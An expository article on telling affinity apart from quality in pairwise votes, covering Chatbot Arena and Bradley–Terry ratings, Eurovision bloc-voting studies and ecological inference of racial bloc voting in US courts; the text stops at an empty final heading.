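# Separating affinity from quality in pairwise human preference data for language models

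## What a pairwise vote measures and why affinity is hard to see in it

Pairwise preference data are records of choices between two answers. A person gives the same request to two language models (the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), reads both answers and picks the one they prefer. Researchers have gathered millions of these choices, and developers use them to rank models and train new ones. They treat a vote as evidence that the winning answer was good. It often was, but people also vote for a brand they trust, a layout they like or an opinion they already hold, and the record shows only which answer won. Analysts of song contests and elections met this problem long before chatbots, and some of their methods also apply here.

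### Collecting votes

The best-known source of such data is Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor votes for one answer, "tie" or "both are bad", and only then learns which models wrote the answers, as Chiang, Zheng and colleagues explain in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). Hiding an output's source from the rater, the person who votes, is called blinding. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site still blinds raters and excludes votes cast after the names appear from its rankings. Chiang and colleagues also used a keyword filter to remove conversations that named a model or its maker.

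The main reason to ask people for a choice instead of a mark out of ten is that it is hard to hold tens of thousands of strangers to one grading standard. Some evidence suggests that experts also do better with pairs. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 51 practising lawyers outputs that a language model had written for 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. When the lawyers compared two outputs, they picked the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time. When they scored outputs against a checklist written by other legal experts, the scores put the pair in the right order only 54.2% of the time, and each evaluation took more than twice as long.

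Developers usually fit a reward model, which learns from pairwise comparisons to score outputs. They then use those scores to train a language model. One vote can serve both ranking and training. Arena's *How It Works* says that visitors' votes shape the public rankings and that some of their feedback goes to developers, who use it to build better models.

### From votes to ratings

The usual way to turn votes into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each competitor a single strength and makes the chance of a win depend on the difference between two strengths. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, then

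P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

The unit of strength is the logit, the logarithm of the odds. A gap of zero means a win rate of 50%, a gap of 0.4 logits means about 60%, and a gap of 1 logit means about 73%. Only differences in strength affect the win rate, so the analyst can put the zero point anywhere. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

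Arena first used the Elo system from chess, which updates ratings after each game and gives recent games more weight. That suits a chess player who improves, but most language models do not change once released. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, announced the switch to Bradley–Terry for this reason.

Arena still uses the chess scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so one logit equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 points. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces the site's code, which sets the scale to 400, the base to 10 and the starting rating to 1000. Arena calls the conversion "purely cosmetic", since it leaves every predicted win rate unchanged. In December 2023, GPT-4-Turbo had 1217 points and an older version of GPT-4 had 1153. The gap of 64 points is 0.37 logits, which gives GPT-4-Turbo an expected win rate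 of 59%.

The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for the rater, so it can hide large differences between populations. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two populations that produce the same pairwise results. In the first, 60% of users rank six models from a to f and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. The second consists of ten small camps, each with a different order. Bradley–Terry puts a, b and c on top in both. Those three include a favourite of every user in the second population, but in the first they are the three models that 40% of users like least.

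The Bradley–Terry model allows raters to differ in a limited way. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) treat a rater's judgement of an output as its true value plus that rater's own bias. The Bradley–Terry formula follows if the difference between the rater's biases for the two outputs has a logistic distribution centred on zero. One person's unusual tastes then average out over many votes, but a leaning that many raters share does not vary around zero, so it becomes part of the fitted strengths.

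### Affinity and quality

Quality here means how well an output serves the request, judged by whether it is correct, complete and clear. Affinity means the part of a preference that comes from the source, brand, style, group or viewpoint an output signals, rather than from its quality.

Quality has to be measured by something other than the votes, such as an answer key, a test of whether the code runs or an expert's score. The votes can conflict with such measures. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that, in clinical questions, the strengths derived from pairwise votes went down as scores on safety-critical criteria went up, and that the winning answers were systematically longer. Agreement among raters is also weak evidence of quality because, as Yang and colleagues point out, raters can agree by all responding to the same surface cue.

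Affinity has several sources, and they call for different remedies. A label or brand can sway anyone who sees it. Blinding removes most of that effect, though perhaps not all if a rater recognises a model by its manner. Style, which includes length, headings, bold type, lists and tone, can also sway raters, and blinding does not remove this effect. People who share a language, country, age or party may also share a preference for outputs that feel familiar. Raters may also favour an answer because it agrees with their views. These last two sources overlap because groups often share opinions, but a group can favour its own idiom even in an answer that contains no opinion.

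Style can be part of quality. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and a wall of text can make a correct answer hard to find. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang imagine one model that is accurate but terse and another that is weaker on substance but writes long, well-formatted answers. They don't say which is better, because for human preference "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's chatbot arena, warns that some raters may go by length or formatting without reading closely. A vote for the tidier answer could therefore come from a rater who found it easier to follow or from one who didn't read closely.

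Differences between groups need the same care, because people also have different needs. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) finds that Arena's votes divide mainly by language, with far more agreement within a language than across languages. A Polish speaker who prefers the model that writes better Polish is judging quality. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, most of them from well-off families. These students vote against answers that mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, and the chatbot learns to leave it out. Low-income students then lose information they badly need so that answers can be slightly more relevant to the majority.

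Estimates of how much individuals differ are uncertain. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) fitted separate rankings for 115 active Arena users and found an average correlation with the overall Bradley–Terry ranking of 0.04. With Elo ratings, the average was 0.43. For 57% of the users, the Bradley–Terry correlation was no different from what a random ordering would give, which could result from a short voting record as easily as from unusual taste.

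### Two groups with opposite leanings

Affinity can reverse a ranking within a group of raters. Suppose, as an invented example, that output B is better than output A by 0.4 logits, so A would win 40% of the votes without any affinity. The raters fall into two groups. Group G leans towards A by 1 logit, and group H leans away from A by 1 logit. In G, A's advantage is −0.4 + 1 = 0.6 logits, and A wins about 65% of votes. In H, it is −0.4 − 1 = −1.4 logits, and A wins about 20%.

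The overall result then depends on who turns up to vote.

| Share of raters in G | A's overall win rate | Gap in a pooled Bradley–Terry fit | Gap in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42% | B ahead by 0.32 logits | 55 |
| 60% | 47% | B ahead by 0.13 logits | 23 |
| 80% | 56% | A ahead by 0.23 logits | 39 |

B is the better output in every row, and its lead should be 69 points. But A ranks first once G makes up just over two thirds of the raters. Even when the groups are the same size, the pooled gap is too small, because averaging win rates is not the same as averaging logits.

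More votes from the same mixture of people will not separate affinity from quality. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a model fitted to pooled votes ranks outputs by their average chance of beating the others, a rule that voting theorists call the Borda count. They also prove that when the differences between raters are hidden, no method can in general recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, however many there are.

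An analyst who knows each rater's group can fit the two groups separately and average the results, weighting the groups equally regardless of size. In the example, this gives (0.6 − 1.4) / 2 = −0.4, which is exactly B's lead in quality.

Averaging works here only because the two leanings, +1 and −1, add up to zero. If H leaned away from A by just 0.2 logits, its figure would be −0.6, the average would be zero and the two outputs would appear to tie. If H had no leaning, the average would put A ahead by 0.1. Let *q* be A's true advantage in quality and let *g* and *h* be the two groups' leanings. The groups' results are *q* + *g* and *q* + *h*, and their average is *q* + (*g* + *h*)/2. The analyst has two measurements and three unknowns. Assuming that the leanings cancel, so that *g* + *h* = 0, supplies the missing equation, but the analyst cannot check this assumption from the votes.

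A leaning that everyone shares is an even worse problem. Suppose all raters favor A by an extra 1 logit, perhaps because it is longer. A now wins 83% of votes in G and 40% in H, and its average advantage is 0.6 logits. The votes would be the same if A really were better by 0.6 logits and the groups leaned by +1 and −1 as before. The groups still differ by 2 logits, so comparing them doesn't reveal the shared leaning.

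Psychometricians, who study how tests measure people, face this problem too. When one group does better on a test question, its members may know more, or the question may favour them. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, show that an analyst can move a fixed amount from one explanation to the other without changing the predicted responses. In their example, three of five questions are fair and the other two favour a group by 0.6 and 0.8 logits. An analyst who wrongly assumes the last question is fair will fit the data equally well, but will conclude that the group is 0.8 logits more able than it is and that the three fair questions are biased against it.

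The analyst needs outside information to resolve this ambiguity, such as an anchor, which is an item known to be fair. With raters, a pair of outputs of known relative quality could serve as the anchor. Without one, the analyst has to assume something about the pattern of bias, for instance that most questions have none. This assumption gives the right answer in Wallin and Huang's example, where three of the five questions are fair, but would give a wrong one if the typical question were biased. The assumption that biases cancel out is another of this kind.

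### Three ways to separate them

Comparing groups of raters, as above, is one way to separate affinity from quality. It requires knowing who the raters are and having either an anchor or an assumption about their leanings, and it can't detect leanings that all the raters share.

Another way is to vary the cue experimentally, by showing the same answer under different brand names or the same content in different layouts, and check whether the votes change. This can detect a leaning that every rater shares, provided that changing the cue doesn't change the substance. That condition is easy to meet when the cue is a label, but much harder when it is length.

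The analyst can instead use existing votes and adjust for measured features. Style control, which Arena uses, adds differences in length, formatting or tone to the ranking model and estimates model strengths with those differences held fixed. This method can also detect a shared taste, if someone thought to measure the relevant feature. But it depends on knowing how the feature, the quality of the output and the vote are related, which is easy to get wrong, as in the case of answer length.

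A confounder is a factor that influences both a measured feature and the vote, and so distorts the feature's apparent effect on the vote. Suppose a researcher scores quality with a checklist and asks how strongly quality drives votes. Padding may raise an answer's checklist score slightly and may also please raters who like long answers. Length is then a confounder, and leaving it out of the analysis makes quality look more influential than it is. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) classes such a common cause as a "good control", a variable that should be included in the analysis.

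A mediator is a feature through which quality affects the vote. Suppose a careful legal answer uses an extra paragraph to cover an exception that a careless one misses, and the rater rewards the extra coverage. Length is then on the path from quality to the vote, so holding it fixed removes real quality along with any bias. Cinelli and colleagues call controlling for a mediator a "bad control" when the goal is to estimate the whole effect of quality. It can be the right choice when the goal is to estimate only the part of the effect that does not pass through the mediator, as *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) notes.

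Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, made that choice openly. In the benchmark they used, an AI judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. One model's win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. They declared length an undesirable mediator, which is a judgement about what makes an answer good, and used a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. This narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

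With human raters, the two roles of length are hard to separate even by experiment. In the lawyers' comparisons, the output from the higher quality level was longer 99.3% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore had the model rewrite the weaker outputs until they were longer than the best ones, and asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. The better output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it, and nothing else changed, about 66% of the original advantage over a coin toss is associated with length. This estimate is imprecise, and the share not associated with length could be anywhere from 6% to 57%. It also "does not identify length bias separately from substantive quality", since the rewriting may have added useful analysis.

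## Eurovision: estimating bloc voting among countries

The Eurovision Song Contest is a televised competition in which countries enter songs and award points to one another's entries. Members of the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, have held it since 1956. In 2008, the BBC commentator Terry Wogan complained about Eastern European countries voting for each other and said that it was "no longer a music contest" (quoted by the statistician Robin Hankin in The Conversation's *Eurovision Song Contest*, 2026). Wogan was describing bloc voting, in which members of a group vote alike, and differently from other groups, over many contests.

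### Points and repeated votes

Since 1975 each country has given 12 points to its favourite song, 10 to the next, then 8, 7 and so on down to 1. The other songs get nothing, and no country can vote for itself. Each list implies many pairwise comparisons. A country that ranks its top ten from 24 rival songs settles 185 of the 276 possible pairs, leaving open only those among the 14 songs without points.

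Juries awarded the points until 1997, when five countries tried telephone voting. All countries used telephone voting in 1998, as Blangiardo and Baio recount in *Evidence of bias in the Eurovision song contest* (2018). Critics then complained that neighbours and emigrants were giving some countries an unfair advantage, and the organisers brought juries back in 2009, according to Maynooth University's *All you need to know about Eurovision voting patterns*. Juries and the public had equal weight from that year, as Eurovoix's *Eurovision 2026* (2026) explains. Since 2016 each country has given two sets of points, one from its jury and one from its public.

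The voting record is useful because the same countries judge each other year after year while, as *Latent Space Modeling of Multidimensional Networks* (2018) points out, the singer and song change. If Cyprus gives Greece 12 points once, the song may have been good, but song quality is a poor explanation if Cyprus does so for a dozen different Greek songs and most other countries don't. The votes don't show whether the cause is language, musical taste, family ties or politics.

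### Blocs, shared culture and vote trading

In 1995, the sociologist Gad Yair published one of the first studies of Eurovision bloc voting. *The Eurovision Song Contest. Is voting political or cultural?* (Ginsburgh and Noury, 2008) reports that Yair found a Western, a Mediterranean and a Northern bloc in votes from 1975 to 1992. Blangiardo and Baio note that Yair did not assess these ties in statistical detail.

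Some apparent blocs could be luck, so later researchers compared real votes with simulated ones. *Examining collusion and voting biases between countries during the Eurovision song contest* (2017) simulated unbiased voting under the rules of each period, then looked for countries whose scores for each other over several years were too high to be chance. For example, each simulated score for 1971 to 1973 was the sum of two random numbers from 1 to 5, regardless of the song. This method can separate preference from luck but not from merit, because a country that sent strong songs several years in a row would also score higher than the simulation predicts.

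In *Love thy Neighbour, Love Thy Kin*, Clerides and Stengos (2012) modelled affinity and objective quality as separate causes of votes. In the 25 contests from 1981 to 2005, they found clusters of countries that exchanged votes regardless of the quality of their entries. Cultural, geographic, economic and political factors all helped predict who gave points to whom.

Such exchanges can look like deals. In 2004 the Netherlands averaged 2.3 points but got 5 from Belgium, while Belgium averaged 3.7 and got 6 from the Netherlands. Ginsburgh and Noury tested whether countries trade votes or simply share a culture. In simplified form, their equation for the points that country *i* gives country *j* is

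points = *a* × (points *j* gave *i* in the previous contest) + *b* × (quality of *j*'s song) − *c* × (linguistic and cultural distance) + other terms

The coefficient *a* measures vote trading. Linguistic distance is the share of 200 basic meanings for which the two countries' words have no common ancestor. Cultural distance uses national survey scores for traits such as individualism. Quality is the average score from other countries.

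In 4,074 votes from 1975 to 2003, *a* was 0.026 when the equation left out linguistic and cultural distance, so 12 points last year would add about 0.3 points this year. With both distances included, *a* fell to 0.014 and was no longer statistically different from zero. Countries with wholly unrelated languages gave each other 0.58 points less than countries with the same language. The average vote was about 2.6 points.

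Ginsburgh and Noury concluded that what looks like political vote trading comes from shared language and culture. Clerides and Stengos found political influences, but the two results are compatible because a country can vote for a political friend without expecting votes in return.

### The voter–performer effect

Blangiardo and Baio estimated how much each country favours each other country, using votes in the finals from 1998 to 2012. The data cover 48 voting countries, 43 performing countries and 1,937 pairs of voter and performer. Each pair could appear up to 15 times, once per contest.

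They treated points as ordered categories because the gap between 10 and 12 points need not mean the same as the gap between 6 and 8. Their method, ordinal logistic regression, extends the logit from a choice between two outcomes to a scale with several steps. For a voter *v*, a performer *p* and any score *s*,

log-odds that *v* gives *p* more than *s* points = μ − λ_*s*

Here λ_*s* is a cut-off that rises with the score, and μ is the voter's propensity to score that performer highly in that year. μ depends on the year, the language of the song, the type of act (a group, a solo woman or a solo man) and a voter–performer effect, α. Only α depends on who is voting, and it is the same in every contest, so it captures whatever is constant in how one country scores another.

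The model assumes that α varies randomly around an expected value:

expected α = overall level + ψ × (shared border) + φ × (migration) + regional leaning towards *p*

The border variable is 1 for neighbouring countries and 0 for all other pairs. The migration variable is meant to capture emigrants who vote for their country of origin. When a pair has only a few votes, the model pulls that pair's α towards the expected value, so one or two unusual contests don't produce an extreme estimate.

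Blangiardo and Baio's model sorts countries into latent, or unobserved, groups by how they vote, rather than using regions defined in advance by geography. Community Notes, a system for adding context to social media posts, infers its raters' viewpoints in a similar way. Four groups fitted better than three or five. One contained the countries of former Yugoslavia, often with Austria and Switzerland, and another consisted mainly of central and southern European countries. The other two overlapped more and covered the former Soviet countries and northern Europe, including the UK and Ireland.

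The border effect, ψ, was 1.21 logits (95% credible interval 1.00 to 1.43), which multiplies the odds of exceeding any given score by about 3.4. If a country had a 20% chance of giving a performer more than 7 points, an otherwise similar neighbour would have a chance of about 46%. The migration effect, φ, was 0.10 (interval 0.08 to 0.13). The size of φ depends on the units in which migration enters the model, so the ratio of ψ to φ does not measure how much more borders matter than migration.

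To find individual cases of bias, Blangiardo and Baio put all the α values on a common scale. They counted a value more than 1.96 standard deviations above the mean as favouritism and one more than 1.96 below it as discrimination. Denmark seemed to favour Sweden, Germany seemed to favour Turkey, and both Cyprus and Albania seemed to favour Greece. The probability of discrimination did not exceed 0.75 for any pair. They concluded that voters show mild favouritism but no discrimination.

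The points system may explain part of that asymmetry. The lowest score a country can give a performer it dislikes is zero, but it also gives zero to every song outside its top ten, so dislike is hard to detect unless the song is popular elsewhere. Each country's points also add up to 58, so giving more to a neighbour leaves fewer for other countries, even if the voter has nothing against them.

### When a country often sends strong songs

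Blangiardo and Baio's model has no direct measure of a song's quality, and the song's language and the type of act are weak indicators of it. If a country sends strong songs year after year, their quality becomes part of α for every voter.

Suppose country P's songs are always 1 logit better than average and its neighbour leans towards P by 0.5 logits. The neighbour's α is then 1.5. Country Q sends average songs, but its neighbour leans towards Q by 1 logit, so that neighbour's α is 1.0. P's neighbour appears more biased, although its leaning is half as large. Even voters with no leaning towards P have an α of 1.0, the same as Q's neighbour.

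The estimates for Greece and Albania could reflect song quality rather than affinity. Many countries' interval estimates for Greece lay entirely above zero, and none lay entirely below. Blangiardo and Baio suggest that migration across Europe may have created general goodwill towards Greece, but good songs would also raise the estimates. Many countries' interval estimates for Albania lay entirely below zero, which could mean that voters cared little for Albania or that its songs were weaker.

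The border effect is less exposed to this problem because the model includes a term for each region's leaning towards each performer. These terms absorb much of the advantage of a country whose songs do well everywhere. The border effect then mostly reflects differences in how neighbours and non-neighbours in the same region judge the same performer.

One remedy is to subtract each performer's average α across all voters. With many voters, the figure for P's neighbour falls to about 0.5, while the figure for Q's neighbour stays near 1. This recovers the leanings only if they cancel out across voters. If all of Europe is fond of Greece, subtracting the average counts that fondness as the quality of Greek songs.

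### The average score as a measure of quality

Several studies use the average score to represent quality from the start. García and Tanase (2013), in *Measuring Cultural Dynamics Through the Eurovision Song Contest*, define a "Friend-or-Foe" coefficient for each vote:

coefficient = (points from this voter − average points from all other voters) / 12

The coefficient is 1 when a country gives 12 points to a song that gets nothing elsewhere, and −1 when a country gives nothing to a song that gets 12 everywhere else. García and Tanase found that cultural distance accounted for 19% of the variation in the average coefficient across 206 pairs of countries. The maximum coefficient is lower for songs that are popular elsewhere. If other countries give a song 8 points on average, a country that gives it 12 has a coefficient of only 0.33, but if they give it 1 point on average, the coefficient is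 0.92. Favouritism towards countries with strong songs will therefore look smaller than it is.

Ginsburgh and Noury took more care to keep affinity out of the average. They excluded the voter's own score and the scores of countries in the performer's bloc, so the measured quality of Ukraine's 2003 song, for instance, did not depend on votes from Poland or Russia. This measure of quality had by far the strongest association with votes. A one standard deviation increase in quality was associated with a 0.53 standard deviation increase in the vote, compared with −0.04 for linguistic distance.

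But this measure of quality is calculated from votes, so it includes any affinity that most countries share. Ginsburgh and Noury also estimated quality from a country's results in the two previous contests, which keeps the current year's votes from appearing on both sides of the equation. This doesn't remove the effect of lasting popularity, since a country that everyone likes would have done well in those contests too.

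Agreement also leaves much of the voting unexplained. The figure of 0.53 implies that the average score accounts for about 28% of the variation in individual votes, and the whole equation accounts for 30%. The remaining 70% includes differences in taste, leanings that the distances don't capture, and chance.

VoxEU's *Cultural proximity and trade* describes a similar adjustment, which economists used to measure affinity between countries rather than the quality of songs. Scores adjusted for quality had a correlation of 0.79 with the raw scores. The article concludes that quality accounts for about a fifth of the variance, but shared variance is the square of the correlation, so the unshared part is about 38%. The adjusted scores were more closely related than the raw ones to most other measures of cultural proximity, as expected if the adjustment removed quality and left affinity.

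### Juries and the public

Jury scores offer a measure of quality independent of the public vote. The EBU's *Eurovision Song Contest voting set for massive change* (2016) announced that each country would give its jury points and public points separately, which lets analysts compare the two for the same song. If Germany's public regularly gives Turkey more points than Germany's jury does, votes from Turkish emigrants are a plausible reason.

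The comparison works only if juries favor particular countries less than the public does. But jurors know which country each song represents, and they come from the same country as the public whose votes they are meant to check. The EBU also found voting irregularities in six juries in 2022, as ESCXTRA reports.

Juries rank every song, while members of the public vote only for their favourites, as Gustar (2023) explains in *Eurovision voting*. Even without national bias, a song that many people quite like can therefore do well with juries, and one with fewer but more devoted fans can do well with the public. Vorobjovas argues in *How public voting has turned Eurovision from a song contest* that audiences increasingly vote emotionally and politically, while juries stay closer to technical musical criteria. A gap between jury and public scores can come from these different criteria or from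 the different voting methods.

Older data do not show which group is the better judge. Ginsburgh and Noury found no significant difference between votes before and after the introduction of telephone voting, but many of the earlier juries consisted of ordinary people, so the comparison was not strictly between experts and the public. In a master's thesis on votes from 1975 to 2018, Bos (2019) measured bias as the gap between a country's points and the quality of its song. Bos found that changes to the voting system reduced the influence of outside factors on that gap.

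### What the leanings reflect

*Economic and political dependencies in cultural voting* (Schoenberg, Ierapetritis and colleagues, 2025) used a gravity model to analyze the points that countries gave each other in the finals from 1995 to 2019. Economists use such models to predict trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them. Countries gave more points to those that were closer, had historical ties with them or traded more with them, according to *IMC Study*, a summary from the team's university, IMC Krems. Diplomatic tensions had no lasting effect, and the effect of emigrant communities was not statistically significant.

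The last result seems to conflict with the clear migration effect that Blangiardo and Baio found, but the two studies cover different years and adjust for different things. People often migrate between countries that are close, trade heavily and share a history, so migration may explain little more once a model includes all these ties. Schoenberg and colleagues also found that richer countries received more points, probably because they spend more on the quality and visibility of their entries. National wealth may therefore be a proxy for quality, which the model doesn't measure.

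Similar biases appear within a single country, where international politics can't explain them. Budzinski and Pannicke, in *Culturally-Biased Voting in the Eurovision Song Contest*, compared Eurovision with a German contest between federal states and found that geographical closeness mattered in both. Charron (2013), in *Voting Bias in the Eurovision Song Contest*, found that friendship influenced votes less in countries with more impartial political institutions.

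### Whether blocs decide the winner

Ukraine won in 2004 with an average of 8.1 points per voting country. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Russia gave it 12 each, and Belarus and Serbia gave it 10. Without those seven countries, its average would still have been about 7. If they had voted like the rest, Ukraine would have received about 30 fewer points, enough to change the result of a close contest. An analyst would also have to remove the favours its rivals received to know whether Ukraine would have lost in 2004.

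Most votes come from countries that don't border the performer's, which limits a bloc's influence on the result. In Ginsburgh and Noury's estimates, ten voters who shared a performer's language would give that performer only about 6 points more in total than ten voters with unrelated languages. Some ties are much stronger than this average, such as the one between Greece and Cyprus. García and Tanase cite research in which a country's position in the voting network affected its chance of winning.

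The evidence suggests that bloc voting mainly changes songs' scores and rankings. It could decide a close contest, but a song needs support well beyond its country's bloc to have a chance of winning. Neither Ginsburgh and Noury nor Blangiardo and Baio recalculated past results without the bloc leanings, so their estimates do not show whether any winner owed its victory to a bloc.

### Disputed votes and the 2026 rules

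Rigging is separate from bloc voting. Spain narrowly beat the UK in 1968, and 40 years later the Spanish presenter José María Íñigo alleged that the vote had been rigged for the dictator Francisco Franco. An Irish television investigation later supported the allegation, according to Hankin's article in The Conversation. A single rigged contest would barely change a voter–performer effect, which reflects what stays constant over many years.

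The recent dispute is about campaigns to mobilise the public. Israel finished fifth in 2024, and in 2025 it won the public vote and came second overall. The Algemeiner's *Eurovision Song Contest Changes Public Voting Rules After Israel Scandal* (2025) reports that some broadcasters then made allegations about the public vote and asked for audits. The EBU denied the allegations, and the contest's director, Martin Green, said he was confident that 2025 had delivered "a valid and robust result".

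None of the methods above could settle this argument. A successful campaign in many countries raises a song's average score, and studies that use the average would count the increase as quality. A large gap between public and jury scores could come from a campaign or from the public liking the song more than the juries did.

For 2026, the EBU cut the maximum number of votes per person from 20 to 10 for each payment method and brought juries back to the semi-finals, according to a letter from Green reproduced in Eurovision Ireland's *ESC26 voting changes announced ahead of Vienna* (2025). Juries grew from five members to seven, according to Eurovisionworld's *Eurovision rule changes for 2026*. New rules also discourage "disproportionate promotion campaigns", particularly those with government support, as Daily Sabah reported.

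An example shows why the limit matters. Suppose 10,000 people vote in a country, and 500 of them each cast 20 votes for the same song, giving it 10,000 votes. The other 9,500 people cast two votes each, and their favourite gets a fifth of these, or 3,800. The first song wins easily with the support of 5% of voters. Under the new limit of 10 votes each, it gets 5,000 votes and still wins.

The EBU has since proposed a more drastic change, in which each voter would choose three favourites, to curb the influence of interest groups (Premec, *Organizatori Eurosonga*, August 2026). Each person would vote once, online, and give the three songs 12, 10 and 8 points, according to Aussievision's *Eurovision could introduce major changes to public voting by 2028* (2026). In the example, the 500 fans could then give their song only 6,000 of the 300,000 points available, about half the average in a field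 of 25 songs. Broadcasters have until 8 January 2027 to respond, and the EBU has not confirmed the change for 2027 or 2028.

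## Racial bloc voting in US courts: separating race from party

American courts also have to work out whether groups vote as blocs, but ballots are secret, so they have less evidence than Eurovision researchers, who can see how each country voted. Officials publish each candidate's total for a precinct, the smallest area for which they report results, and the census gives the racial make-up of its residents. Neither source shows how the precinct's Black voters voted. King (1997), in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, points out that surveys seldom cover these elections and are hard to trust when voters divide by race.

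Courts need to separate race from party because Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 prohibits voting rules that give a racial group less opportunity than other voters to elect the representatives it wants. District lines can have this effect, which lawyers call vote dilution. If a state spreads Black voters across districts with white majorities, and the two groups prefer different candidates, the Black voters' candidates will usually lose.

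### What plaintiffs had to show

For 40 years the test for vote dilution came from the Supreme Court's *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986). Black voters in North Carolina had challenged districts that the state drew in 1982, most of which each elected several legislators. The Court set three conditions. The minority had to be large enough, and live close enough together, to form a majority in a single-member district. It had to be politically cohesive, which plaintiffs could prove by showing that its members usually voted for the same candidates. And the white majority had to vote as a bloc enough to usually defeat those candidates. Plaintiffs who met all three conditions still had to persuade the court that, given the state's history and other circumstances, elections were not equally open to them.

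The political scientist Bernard Grofman supplied most of the evidence on bloc voting, drawn from 53 elections with Black candidates. In 11 of 16 primaries, between 71% and 92% of Black voters supported the Black candidate. White support for Black candidates in the primaries ranged from 8% to 50%. In all but two of the 53 elections, the result would have been different if only white voters had voted than if only Black voters had. Grofman did not measure how good the candidates were, and the legal test did not require him to.

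### Estimating votes from precinct totals

These percentages are estimates, and one of Grofman's two methods was ecological regression, which infers the behaviour of groups from totals for places. Let *X* be the Black share of a precinct's voters. If a fraction *b* of the Black voters and a fraction *w* of the other voters support a candidate, then

candidate's share = *bX* + *w*(1 − *X*) = *w* + (*b* − *w*)*X*

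This is an accounting identity, so it holds in every precinct. The analyst observes the candidate's share and *X*, but not *b* or *w*. With many precincts, they can plot the candidate's share against *X* and fit a straight line.

Suppose the line is 15% + 0.70*X*. The candidate would get 15% of the vote in a precinct with no Black voters, so the estimate of *w* is 15%. In a precinct with only Black voters, the candidate would get 15% + 70%, so the estimate of *b* is 85%.

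The method needs *b* and *w* to be unrelated, on average, to the racial make-up of the precinct. They can vary from place to place, but white voters in mostly Black precincts must not differ systematically from white voters elsewhere. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, show how badly this assumption can fail. In the 1968 presidential election, the segregationist George Wallace did worse in South Carolina counties with more Black residents, but in North Carolina he did better in such counties. Only 0.3% of Black voters in a survey of the former Confederate states reported voting for him, yet extrapolating the North Carolina trend would suggest that Black voters supported him more than white voters did. White voters in North Carolina supported Wallace most strongly in the areas where more Black people lived.

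A good fit does not prevent this error. In the invented example, suppose support for the candidate rises with *X* within both groups, perhaps because precincts with more Black voters are also poorer. The table shows three possibilities for a precinct where half the voters are Black.

| Rise in each group's support from a precinct with no Black voters to one with only Black voters | Support among Black voters | Support among other voters | Candidate's share |
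|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 15% | 50% |
| 20 points | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| 70 points | 50% | 50% | 50% |

All three produce the same line across precincts. In the last row, neighbours of different races vote alike, and the pattern comes entirely from differences between neighbourhoods. Grofman's other method, extreme case analysis, uses precincts where nearly everyone is of one race. It would give about 85% and 15% in every row, so agreement between the two methods does not rule out the lower rows.

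Real estimates of racial polarisation seem to be too high. Kuriwaki and McCartan tried several methods on data where the true answer was known, and all of them tended to overestimate it, partly because Black voters in heavily Black neighbourhoods had too much influence on the estimates for all Black voters. Such an error would have to be very large to account for a gap like the one in Durham County's 1978 primary, where 92% of Black voters and 16% of white voters supported Spaulding, a Black candidate.

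### King's method

Ecological regression can also give impossible answers, such as 115% of Black voters supporting the Democrats. King's method avoids these by first calculating the range of support that the totals allow. In the invented example, a precinct that is 80% Black gives the candidate 71% of its votes, so between 64% and 89% of its Black voters must have supported the candidate. The lower bound assumes that every other voter supported the candidate, which leaves 51 of the 71 points to come from Black voters (51/80). The upper bound assumes that no other voter did, so all 71 points came from Black voters (71/80).

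The limits are much wider in mixed areas. In one Ohio district that King describes, Black residents made up 68% of the voting-age population and a Black Democrat received 19,896 votes in 1990. The district had 25,706 white residents of voting age, so based on the totals alone, Black voters could have cast anywhere from none to all of the candidate's votes. Precinct figures narrow the range, especially where one group predominates.

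King then uses a statistical model to estimate where the true values lie within the limits. Each precinct has its own *b* and *w*, and the model treats these pairs as draws from a bell-shaped distribution cut off at 0% and 100%. The analyst estimates the distribution from all the precincts together, then uses it to find the most plausible values for each one. This relaxes the assumption that *b* and *w* are the same in every precinct, and it uses the limits to constrain the estimates.

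The basic model still assumes that *b* and *w* are unrelated to *X*. King's extensions allow them to change with *X* or with outside information about the precincts, but the analyst must then choose how they change. Kuriwaki and McCartan explain that adding covariates, such as income or region, weakens the assumption, which then has to hold only among precincts that are alike in those respects. If it fails even there, no method can reliably give the right answer.

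An analyst who doubts the assumption can calculate a range instead of a single figure. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) derives the limits of the range from assumptions about the direction of differences, both between groups in the same neighbourhood and within a group across neighbourhoods. In the example above, suppose the analyst assumes only that Black voters are at least as favourable to the candidate as their neighbours, and that each group's support does not fall as the Black share of the precinct rises. Then the gap between neighbours could be anything from 0 to 70 points, with the regression's estimate at the top of the range.

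### Whether groups differ, and why

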